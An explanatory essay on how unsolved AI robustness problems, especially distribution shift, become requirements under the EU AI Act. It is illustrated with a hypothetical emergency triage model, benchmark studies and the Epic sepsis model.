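# What happens when open AI safety problems become compliance requirements

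## How a research problem becomes a requirement

Laws, technical standards and purchasing contracts increasingly require AI systems to be robust, secure, explainable and open to human oversight. Researchers are working on all of these properties, but for several they do not yet have a reliable way to build them in or even test for them. A company that sells AI may therefore owe a regulator or a customer something that nobody knows how to guarantee. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 and applying in stages, contains many duties of this kind.

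A hypothetical company builds a model that ranks the patients waiting in an emergency department, using each patient's age, vital signs and the nurse's short note. The company develops and tests the model on records from three hospitals, gets good results at all three, and sells it to a fourth. The fourth hospital has older patients, a different record system and nurses who use their own shorthand. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. They call a model robust to the extent that it keeps its performance when conditions change. The good results are real, but the fourth hospital cannot use them to work out how many urgent patients the model will put at the back of the queue.

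Under the AI Act such a product is high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. Emergency triage systems appear in point 5(d) of *Annex III*, the Act's list of sensitive uses. *Essential Services*, a European Commission page of worked examples, applies that point to systems that prioritise emergency patients "without performing clinical assessment" or diagnosis. A model that reads vital signs comes close to clinical assessment, and a product that performs assessment or diagnosis may count as a medical device. A medical device is high-risk by a separate route if it needs approval from a notified body, an independent assessor, which in practice means roughly Class IIa devices and above (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*). The robustness duty is the same on both routes, but it applies from 2 December 2027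 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These dates follow an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Four things that can be missing

A safety goal is an open problem when it lacks at least one of four things: an agreed definition, a valid measurement, a method for achieving it, and a justified threshold for calling a system good enough.

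Fairness has no agreed technical definition. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law review article by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), uses it as an example of a goal with competing technical definitions. One hospital may want its triage model to miss emergencies at the same rate for men and women, and to raise false alarms at the same rate for both. Another may want a given score to mean the same risk for both sexes. If men and women differ in how often they arrive seriously ill, no imperfect model can meet both definitions exactly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in a 2017 paper, so someone has to choose between the definitions because more engineering will not remove the conflict.

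The more awkward gap in explainability is measurement. A hospital can ask its nurses whether the model's explanations help them, but their answers show whether the explanations are convincing, not whether they report what actually moved a patient up the list. The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can "correctly interpret" its output, but Marino's 2024 blog post, *The EU AI Act's technical tension areas*, found no agreement in the literature on how to define explainability, let alone how to evaluate it.

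In security, testers can tell when an attack has worked, but they lack a reliable method of defence. Adversarial examples, for instance, are inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err. After a decade of research on them, Marino counted such attacks among the threats that developers "simply cannot parry".

The threshold can be missing even when everything else is in place. Suppose the triage company could measure exactly how often its model ranks an urgent patient too low. It would still need to know what rate is acceptable. It could derive a figure from the error rate of experienced nurses, the harm that a missed emergency does, or the rates of rival products, and these figures may differ. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) translates articles of the AI Act into tests that a software pipeline runs before every release. It concludes that any pass/fail gate must "manufacture a threshold",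 and that the remaining question is how to do so transparently.

Guha and colleagues sort the difficulties slightly differently, into goals for which the technology does not exist, goals with competing interpretations, and goals that engineers can reach only by giving up some of another value. For the third kind, regulators mostly have to set thresholds. A regulator who wants both more privacy and less discrimination, for example, has to decide how much of each is enough. On their account, a rule that every AI system must explain its predictions would face all three difficulties.

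The triage company can test on held-out patients, retrain on more varied records and monitor the model after installation, and all three are worth doing. The problem is still open because the company cannot prove before the sale that the model will perform as well at a hospital whose data the company has never seen.

### From the law to the purchasing form

A law states a goal and attaches consequences to missing it. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no figure, so people have to work out what that means for a particular product. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) likens this to requirements engineering, the part of software development in which engineers turn a client's wishes into specifications. It says someone must interpret the abstract duty, assign it to a responsible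 person and convert it into technical and organisational controls.

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on terms, test procedures and records to keep, so that each company has less to work out for itself. Standards are usually written by consensus inside a private organisation. For the AI Act, the main organisations are CEN and CENELEC, two European non-profit bodies. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, Ebers objected in *Standardizing Artificial Intelligence* that this arrangement gives too much power to private bodies with little democratic control. The complaint has persisted, as in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, dated 27 November 2026.

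Standards are also slow and expensive to write. Guha and colleagues recall that the US standards institute NIST and the FBI began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967. A standard on fingerprint ridges followed in 1986 and one for exchanging live scans in 1993, but ten-finger collection at all American visa posts and airports began only in 2008. They cite an estimate that a company spends over $300,000 a year to keep one engineer in standards meetings. They also warn that AI moves so fast that committees may settle for rudimentary standards because only those will last.

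An audit compares a system, or the company behind it, with a set of criteria. The provider's own staff, a customer or an independent party can carry it out. The fourth hospital would be auditing its supplier if it asked to run the triage model on its own past records before paying. Auditors need criteria that are specific enough to apply consistently but not so narrow that they miss the harm. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, required a bias audit but set no standard for one. The city postponed enforcement twice after receiving many comments and questions. Its final rule, in April 2023, specified required metrics, chiefly an "impact ratio" that compares how groups defined by sex, race and ethnicity fare. That ratio may not capture discrimination in hiring, and Guha and colleagues point out that a badly chosen metric can make disparities worse.

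A certificate is a short statement that an assessor found the criteria met. Its shortness makes it useful but also means that most of the evidence stays in the file. The purchasing checklist is even shorter, and the supplier can answer many of the buyer's questions on it with a tick or a copy of the certificate.

The doctors at the fourth hospital might want to know whether the triage model will keep working on their patients. The legislator asks for an appropriate level of robustness. The standards committee cannot write a test for every hospital, so it describes how a provider should plan, run and record robustness tests. The auditor checks that the company's file contains the plan and records, and the hospital's purchasing officer checks for a certificate. Everyone may do their job honestly, and every check may pass, without anyone answering the doctors' question. A buyer can also write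 a standard into a contract without any law requiring it, and checks on paperwork can replace the original question there too.

### Running the test and passing it

Much depends on whether the research problem becomes a process requirement or an outcome requirement. A process requirement obliges someone to do or document something, such as testing the model on data from a hospital that contributed nothing to its training and keeping the report. An outcome requirement obliges someone to achieve a result, such as ensuring that, at each hospital using the model, no more than a stated share of urgent patients receive a low priority.

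A company can fully meet a process requirement while the underlying problem stays unsolved. Once it has run the test and filed the report, it has complied, even if the model did poorly or the result is hard to interpret, unless another rule requires a specific response to a poor result. The outcome requirement protects patients more directly, but it needs a threshold that nobody has justified, and there is no method for proving compliance before sale. Legislators and committees who face an open problem therefore have a reason to prefer process requirements. Guha and colleagues describe a further step in that direction, the SOC 2 certification in cybersecurity, which verifies that a company has rigorous internal controls and follows them, without checking it against specific technical standards. This approach is more adaptable, as they say, but such a certificate would tell the hospital how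 the supplier runs its business and give only indirect evidence about the model.

Turning an unsolved problem into a legal duty can do damage in two ways. If the law requires an outcome, the duty may be impossible to meet, and honest providers either leave the market or overstate what they know. If the law requires a process, compliance may be easy but be little evidence of safety. Critics of the AI Act have mostly complained about impossible duties, but the triage example suggests that duties providers can meet without showing much about safety deserve at least as much attention.

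### Who says the problems are unsolved

The claim to be tested is that unsolved problems enter laws, standards, certificates and contracts as if they had been solved. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) cite scholars who hold similar views. They sketch software in which one component, the Inspector, checks an AI system against the law, and another, the Mechanic, repairs whatever fails. Because the Mechanic needs a tool for every possible defect, they had to ask which tools exist. They report that scholars think there are none for parts of transparency, human oversight, data quality, robustness, explainability and security.

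Those who give that answer include Maria-Camilla Fiazza, who wrote in 2021 about medical robots; Microsoft, in its response that year to the Commission's consultation; the journalist Melissa Heikkilä; Guha and colleagues; and Marino himself. A partly separate group doubts that anyone can measure compliance. Marino and Lane cite Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, who expect measurement to be difficult or even impossible, and the British government's Committee on Standards in Public Life, which, among others, finds no agreed benchmarks for bias. On large language models, they quote the stronger claim that it is "impossible to demonstrate compliance with a given regulatory specification", and cite Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell among its sources.

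This shows that serious people hold the claim, but it is weaker evidence that the claim is true of the Act as adopted. Fiazza, Microsoft and Heikkilä were commenting on a draft, and legislators later changed at least one of the most criticized provisions. The 2021 proposal required training data to be free of errors, while the final Article 10 requires this "to the best extent possible". Marino's 2024 post still lists the duty as arguably unattainable, based on two works from 2021 and 2022.

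The two critics' texts are also narrower than they appear in the survey. Guha and colleagues write chiefly about proposals for federal regulation in the United States, though they say their framework applies elsewhere. In their chapter on auditing, they name robustness as one of the values for which regulators hope for more than available evaluation methods can deliver, but they develop the point through fairness. Marino addresses the AI Act directly and writes that in places it "requires the solving of an 'open problem'". He immediately adds that researchers cannot deliver "without serious trade-offs", and he argues the point for explainability and security, mentioning robustness only in a list. Neither Marino nor Guha and colleagues make the case for the triage model's particular difficulty.

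Defenders of the Act can reply that its drafters knew all this and chose terms such as an "appropriate" level and "as resilient as possible" so that providers could comply using the methods available at the time. The word "appropriate" is not strong evidence on its own, because EU product law states its essential requirements in general terms even where the engineering is well understood. Article 15's second paragraph is better evidence. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, which suggests the drafters knew that adequate ones did not yet exist. However, the duty to resist attacks in the same article opens with no such qualification. It says systems "shall be resilient" and leaves only the choice of technical solutions to what is appropriate.

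*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) takes the contrary view further and treats the uncertainty as a reason for authorities, companies and affected people to learn quickly from how the rules work in practice. On this view, it is sensible to start with an imprecise duty and tighten it as evidence comes in. That could well be right for the triage model, provided that the fourth hospital's results reach the people who revise the standard and the purchasing officer knows what the word "appropriate" concedes. Otherwise the officer will read the certificate as a promise about patients on whom the company has never tested the model.

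## Robustness to distribution shift and why it is unsolved

Let x be the information a model receives about a patient and y the right answer, here whether the patient's case is urgent. P(x, y) is the frequency of each combination of x and y at the triage company's first three hospitals, and Q(x, y) is the frequency at the fourth. A distribution shift is a difference between P and Q. The part of the distribution that has changed determines what the company can notice or correct.

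### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same record are equally likely to be urgent in both places. In symbols, P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y | x) = Q(y | x). The fourth hospital's older patients are an example if an 85-year-old with a given pulse and note is as likely to be urgent there as elsewhere. The model may still do worse, because it learned from few people of that age. The company can detect this shift from the records without knowing who was urgent, and it can retrain the model with more weight on earlier patients who resemble the new ones. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) gives an error guarantee for such reweighting, but the guarantee assumes P(y | x) = Q(y | x).

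In label shift, the share of urgent patients changes, but urgent and non-urgent patients each look the same as before: P(y) ≠ Q(y) while P(x | y) = Q(x | y). Suppose the model raises an alarm for 90% of urgent patients (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of the rest (its specificity). At a hospital where 20% of patients are urgent, 1,000 arrivals include 200 urgent patients, who set off 180 alarms, and 800 others, who set off 80, so about 69% of the alarms are right. If the fourth hospital doubles as a walk-in clinic and only 2% of its patients are urgent, 1,000 arrivals produce 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16% are right. The model's accuracy is 90% at both hospitals, so nurses at the fourth couldn't tell from accuracy alone that most of their alarms would be false. They may well stop responding to them.

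In concept shift, the correct answer for the same record changes, so P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). If nurses at the first three hospitals write "CP" for chest pain and nurses at the fourth write it for chronic pain, a record from the fourth hospital should get a different place in the queue from an identical record at the other three. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) write in *WILDS* that many shifts in medicine are of this kind, because clinical procedures and the definitions of conditions change.

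All of these can occur together in one hospital, and the model can add to them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) mentions a new X-ray machine, which changes how images look, and feedback loops, in which a model's output alters the data it later receives. The triage model would start such a loop if the patients it ranked low waited longer and became sicker.

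### A bound on the error at a new hospital

The usual statistical guarantees assume that test data and later data come from the same distribution, and they lapse when it changes, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a weaker guarantee that survives any shift. For a model h that sorts cases into two classes,

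error of h under Q ≤ error of h under P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The company can estimate the error under P from its own tests. The divergence d measures how much the two patient populations differ, relative to the family of models from which the company chose h. For any two models in that family, the rate at which their predictions differ can change between the first three hospitals and the fourth. The largest such change for any pair is ½ d. The joint-error term λ is the lowest sum of error at the first three hospitals and error at the fourth that any single model in the family can reach.

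To prove the bound, let h* be the model that reaches this lowest total. At the fourth hospital, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher than at the first three hospitals, where it is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Estimating d takes no labels, because checking whether two models disagree about a patient doesn't require knowing which is right. A batch of records from the fourth hospital is enough, and the full theorem adds an allowance for the size of the batch. But λ includes an error rate at the fourth hospital, so estimating it requires knowing which of that hospital's patients were truly urgent. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls the term "nonestimable", and *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*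 (2021) says researchers typically assume it is small but should not ignore it. Once the company has enough labelled patients from the fourth hospital to estimate λ, it can measure the model's error there directly and hardly needs the bound.

The "CP" example shows that λ can be large without the company noticing. Suppose the records at the fourth hospital look exactly like the earlier ones, so d is zero, and the model errs on 2% of patients at the first three hospitals. Suppose also that 10% of records have a different right answer at the fourth. Every possible model is wrong about each of those records in one place or the other, so λ is at least 10%. The model's true error at the fourth hospital is then at least 8%, but without labels from that hospital, the company would still estimate it at 2%.

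Ben-David and colleagues expected such disagreements about the right answer to be small in practice. One of their examples is applying a spam filter to a new user, and people mostly agree on what spam is. The assumption is less plausible for hospitals with their own shorthand. The bound can also be far higher than the actual error. If the models in the family can recognise the fourth hospital's record format, they can distinguish its patients from all the others, so ½ d reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%, even if the format doesn't affect the triage model.

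### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the company tests its model on 3,000 independent cases, all urgent patients from the first three hospitals, and finds no dangerous misses. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the company can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. This bound applies only to patients drawn from the same mix as the test cases.

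Suppose 5% of urgent patients at the fourth hospital are of a kind the tests didn't include, such as very old people whose heart attacks begin with confusion instead of chest pain, and the model misses 40% of them. These patients alone bring the overall miss rate to 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%. Even if the model misses no more than 0.1% of the other urgent patients, its overall miss rate is about twenty times the upper bound the company gave in good faith.

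More testing at the first three hospitals would not help. With 30,000 clean cases from those hospitals, the company's upper bound would fall to 0.01%, but the miss rate at the fourth hospital would still be 2%. A random sample of 150 urgent patients from the fourth hospital would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one miss.

### Benchmarks and identical models

Three large studies from 2020 tested how common such failures are and whether better training prevents them. *WILDS*, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues built with specialists in each field, contains ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as new hospitals, cameras, countries and users. One dataset, for tumour detection, has about 456,000 tissue images from five hospitals. Standard models reached 93.2% accuracy on new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but 70.3% on images from a hospital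 that had supplied none. On another dataset, of toxic comments online, accuracy was 92.2% on average but 56.0% for the worst-served demographic group.

The team also tried three training methods designed to resist distribution shift. On the tumour task, all three did worse than standard training, with accuracies of 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4%. The only clear improvement was on the toxic comments, where the best method raised accuracy for the worst group to 70.0%, still far below the average.

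These figures don't measure how often shift does damage, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped. They rejected others on which real shifts made little difference, including driving scenes from different places and Yelp reviews by different users. In another rejected dataset, on police searches for weapons in New York, models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training on those groups specifically did not help, so shift was not the cause. The tumour figures may also overstate the effect of shift, because they compare images from different hospitals and the test hospital's images may simply be harder to classify.

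*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training under equal conditions. Its testbed, DomainBed, contained seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained each method on all but one domain and tested it on the one left out. They tried 20 random settings for each method, chose among them in three ways and repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 neural networks. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the best specialised method 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings.

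This result covers methods from 2020 on partly artificial datasets, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that better methods may exist. Their more general explanation is that every method assumes something stays the same between the training domains and the new one. They call these assumptions "untestable" because data from the new domain are missing. The λ in the bound raises the same difficulty.

Models with nearly the same test score may perform very differently when the data changes, so a company can't tell from the score alone which kind of model it has. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On the standard test they scored almost the same, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a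 standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The standard score hardly predicted which models would be most accurate on the pixelated images. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, a more natural shift, the standard deviation was only about twice as large as on ordinary photographs.

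The same team trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again identical except for random starting values. The team tested the models on 3,712 images from the usual sources and 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between models on the new camera. Two models gave similarly reliable probabilities on every familiar camera, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. The triage company could therefore retrain its model on the same data, get the same test results and ship a product that behaves differently at the fourth hospital.

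Koh and colleagues found less of this variation. Across eight of their datasets, results varied between repeated runs by 2.6 points on new domains and 2.0 on familiar ones. This may be because they trained on several domains and used shifted data to help choose their models. That gives the company a reason to collect records from many hospitals and to set aside those from at least one hospital for choosing between models.

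### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented clinical case closely resembles the triage example. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

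In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

Part of that gap came from a disagreement over what counted as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said they did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. The 2021 result therefore reflects both the change of hospital and the change of definition.

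Comparisons between hospitals give better evidence of shift. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. It attributes 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance, but in samples this large even modest differences produce such a figure.

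One likely cause is that the model relied on doctors' own judgment, because it used antibiotic orders as a warning sign and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before any tests or treatment. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that similarly relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. A model that uses such shortcuts can test well and then fail wherever doctors work differently or wait for the model before acting.

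Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and it is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

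The improvement came with a change in method, as every site tuned the new version on its own past patients before switching it on. Wong and colleagues therefore could not judge how the model performs at a hospital that skips this step. Even after tuning, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 on a scale of 0 to 100 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. At those settings, 13% of the flagged visits at Michigan involved sepsis, compared with 25% at Emory. Label shift cannot fully explain this gap, because sepsis was slightly more common at Michigan, which on its own would make a larger share of its alarms correct.

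The AUROC also depends on the unit of counting. At Emory it was 0.90 when the researchers counted each visit once and 0.76 when they counted every score the model produced during a visit, so a supplier could truthfully report either figure.

### Language models and robots

Newer models learn from far larger and more varied data, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about Google's Gemini language models, credits large-scale pretraining with a general improvement in robustness to shift. But it says that current language models remain vulnerable to many shifts in everyday use, including very long inputs and conversations with many turns. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states, also perform poorly under these conditions, so a safety check that relies on them may become less reliable at the same time as the model.

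Work on detectors of AI-written text has reproduced the older benchmark results with newer tools. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that a detector trained on nine of the ten subject areas in a standard collection scored well below its level on familiar subjects when tested on the tenth, whichever subject was left out. Training on several collections combined raised the scores on unfamiliar subjects, but they remained far below the scores on familiar ones. More varied data is still the obvious thing for a developer to try, but it does not guarantee that the detector will work on the next source of text.

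A shift is also harder to define for a general-purpose language model. The triage company can list the hospitals that supplied its records, whereas a chatbot's users may type anything. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) points out that researchers lack a natural way to model language as a distribution, which makes it harder to tell familiar input from unfamiliar input. It proposes measuring changes in users' prompts without labels. A provider could use this measurement, like d in the bound, to detect that its users have changed, but not to tell whether the model's answers are still right.

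*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with shifts in variables that the text doesn't record. A nurse's note might not mention, for example, that ambulances take the worst cases to another building. According to the paper, ignoring such variables can make estimates of performance in the new setting too optimistic, and correcting for the visible changes can still leave a model brittle. The paper derives a limit on performance that depends on how strong the hidden variables are. This is progress because a company can work out how strong they would have to be to cause harm, though it still has to judge how strong they actually are at a given hospital.

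Agents carry out a task over many steps, so conditions can also change partway through. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a benchmark for models that control robots, built because the original LIBERO test resembled the training data too closely. It separates changes made before the robot starts from changes made while it is working. A robot that can handle a rearranged kitchen may still fail if someone moves the cup it is reaching for.

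### Which of the four things are missing

Robustness has an agreed definition only case by case. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) collect competing meanings of the word from across AI research and argue that it is incomplete until someone specifies which aspect of performance must hold steady and under which changes. The triage company could promise that its miss rate will stay steady when patients are older or the record system changes. The fourth hospital's doctors want a broader promise, because a new hospital may differ in ways that nobody has listed.

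The company can measure the miss rate at the fourth hospital if the hospital supplies a representative sample of patients and its doctors agree on who was urgent. Without those labels, the company can't validly measure the rate, and the dispute over billing codes in the Epic case shows that labels can be contested too. Even a good measurement becomes outdated as patients and procedures change, which is one reason to keep monitoring a model after the sale.

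No method guarantees that a model will perform well at a hospital whose data the supplier hasn't used, though varied training data, large-scale pretraining and local tuning all reduce the risk. Local tuning probably has the best record in the sepsis case, but it requires data from the new hospital, so it doesn't make the model reliable at hospitals that are still unseen. A supplier can deal with much of the problem in practice by tuning and testing its model at every customer's site, but small hospitals and small suppliers may not be able to afford this.

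The threshold is the least developed of the four. Tamponi and colleagues say only that the tolerable loss of performance depends on the context and should be smaller where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. Wong and colleagues compared their four sites at a common alarm setting, chosen to catch 60% of sepsis cases and therefore miss 40%. They describe this setting as simulating a "highly sensitive" alarm.

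## What the EU AI Act demands and who fills in the details

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not mention distribution shift. EU product law leaves details like this to technical standards, and the European standard on robustness became a separate project only in August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

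Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires a system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its lifecycle. The triage company would therefore have to plan for a new record system in the model's third year. It is less clear that the company must also plan for differences between two hospitals in the same year, because "lifecycle" refers to time, not place.

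Under the second paragraph, the Commission is meant to work on benchmarks and measurement methods with metrology authorities, which are responsible for the science of measurement. The paragraph sets no deadline, and the provider's duty applies even if the benchmarks never appear.

The third paragraph requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. It doesn't mention robustness, but Article 13 partly makes up for that by requiring the instructions to give the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The triage company would probably have to warn the fourth hospital that older patients or a different record system could make the model less accurate, but the hospital would still not know by how much.

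The fourth paragraph covers robustness. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from contact with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. If the triage server crashes, for example, the nurses can go back to ranking patients themselves. Backups suit failures that someone notices. At the fourth hospital, the model would keep running and produce a plausible but wrong order, so nobody would have a reason to switch.

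The wording also fits distribution shift poorly. An older patient population is neither an error nor a fault, though a lawyer might call the nurses' different shorthand an inconsistency. Article 10, on data, fits better because it requires the provider's datasets to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is meant to work, as far as its purpose requires. Records from three hospitals may be enough for a model sold only to similar hospitals but too few for one sold to every emergency department in Europe.

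The fourth paragraph ends with a rule on feedback loops, which covers only systems that continue to learn after sale.

The fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, is much more specific. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". The drafters took these terms directly from machine-learning research, but they left out distribution shift, which was just as familiar to researchers.

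### The state of the art and the presumption of conformity

Article 8 also affects how much Article 15 demands in practice. It says providers must meet the requirements in light of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Act doesn't define that phrase, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gives a definition that standard writers must use. It defines the state of the art as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time" that rests on consolidated findings and counts as good practice. This need not include the latest research while that is still experimental.

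This clause largely answers the complaint that the robustness duty is impossible to meet. Article 15, read together with Article 8, can hardly require a guarantee for unseen hospitals when no accepted method provides one. As a result, the triage company may comply fully and still sell a model that fails at the fourth hospital. But the clause can also make the duty stricter. If the kind of local tuning that accompanied the better results of Epic's second sepsis model became accepted practice, a supplier that skipped it would struggle to call its product "as resilient as possible".

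Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise. The Commission requests such a standard, a European standards organisation drafts it and puts it out for comment, and the Commission checks the result. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only after this publication. The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985.

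Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that ignores them has to show for itself that its system is robust enough. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply, which shifts much of that work to the authorities. To rebut this presumption for the triage model, an authority would probably need evidence from the hospital where the model failed, including reliable labels showing which patients were urgent. The company did not have these data before the sale.

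### From legal terms to machine-learning terms

Nolte and colleagues (2025) read the fourth paragraph of Article 15 as requiring what the research literature calls non-adversarial robustness, the ability to keep performing despite shifted or noisy data. They read the fifth as requiring adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks. On this reading, the older patients at the fourth hospital fall under the fourth paragraph, even though its wording suggests breakdowns.

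The drafting history partly supports Nolte and colleagues. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds treated resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness". The Commission's 2021 proposal was the first official document to separate the two and move attacks to cybersecurity. That explains why the fourth paragraph omits attacks, but it is weaker evidence that the drafters meant the paragraph to cover every kind of distribution shift. Nolte and colleagues present their mapping as a simple aid to explanation, and courts have yet to test it.

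The separation doesn't match the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act, which counts accidental events as cyber threats too. Article 42 of the AI Act lets a certificate under that law serve as evidence of cybersecurity under Article 15. The same accident could therefore be a cybersecurity matter for the certificate and a robustness matter under the AI Act.

Nolte and colleagues also ask how an "appropriate" level in the first paragraph fits with "as resilient as possible" in the fourth. They treat the first as a general principle that the second makes more specific, so the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible. They then soften this reading considerably, because Article 9, on risk management, lets providers balance requirements against each other and leave an acceptable residual risk, and Article 8 ties the requirements to the state of the art.

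Nolte and colleagues conclude that the wording is stricter for robustness, where a system must be "as resilient as possible", than for cybersecurity, where it need only be "resilient". The opposite reading is at least as natural, because "as possible" may also excuse a provider who could do no better. They argue for their reading on the grounds that accidental causes of failure are mostly within the provider's control, while attackers are not. That is true of a software fault, but much less true of problems that arise in a hospital whose patients and procedures the provider has never seen.

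The word "consistently" leaves a similar gap. Researchers often measure fluctuations in a system's performance by the variance of a metric over time, and Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance could count as consistent. They also point out that some variation is unavoidable and that the acceptable amount depends on the context. It is also unclear whether "lifecycle" covers only the years in use or also design and development.

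Researchers usually measure robustness by how little a model's accuracy differs between familiar and changed data. Nolte and colleagues warn that the choice of metric can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 20% of patients at the first three hospitals are urgent, and the triage model classifies 90% of them and 90% of the others correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. At the fourth hospital, 10% are urgent, and the model catches only 60% of them but classifies 96% of the others correctly. Out of 1,000 patients, it gets 60 urgent and 864 non-urgent cases right. Its accuracy rises to 92.4%, even though the share of urgent patients it misses has risen from 10% to 40%.

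The Act leaves room for better metrics. Article 15(3) refers to "relevant accuracy metrics", which Nolte and colleagues take to mean that accuracy is a broad goal providers can measure in several ways. But they conclude that the provider chooses the metric, and they want standards and official guidelines to explain how to choose.

Article 15 also regulates whole systems, whereas most research concerns models. Besides the model, the triage product includes a database, a screen for the nurses and software that prepares the records. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. They acknowledge that components may depend on one another, which could well cause the triage product to fail. The ranking model might pass every test while another component misreads the nurses' shorthand and feeds it bad data.

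The rule on feedback loops also has a gap, because the triage model could start a loop through the waits it causes, even if it learns nothing after the sale. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the general duty in the first paragraph may still cover such a loop if it makes the model less accurate.

They look to the standards and guidelines to settle most of these points. So the standard writers have to decide what consistency means, how to choose a metric and what robustness includes, as well as describe the tests.

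### What the Commission ordered

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. In September 2024 the two organisations reported significant delays. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that reflected the final law and set a deadline of 31 August 2025. The new request covers ten subjects, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity listed separately.

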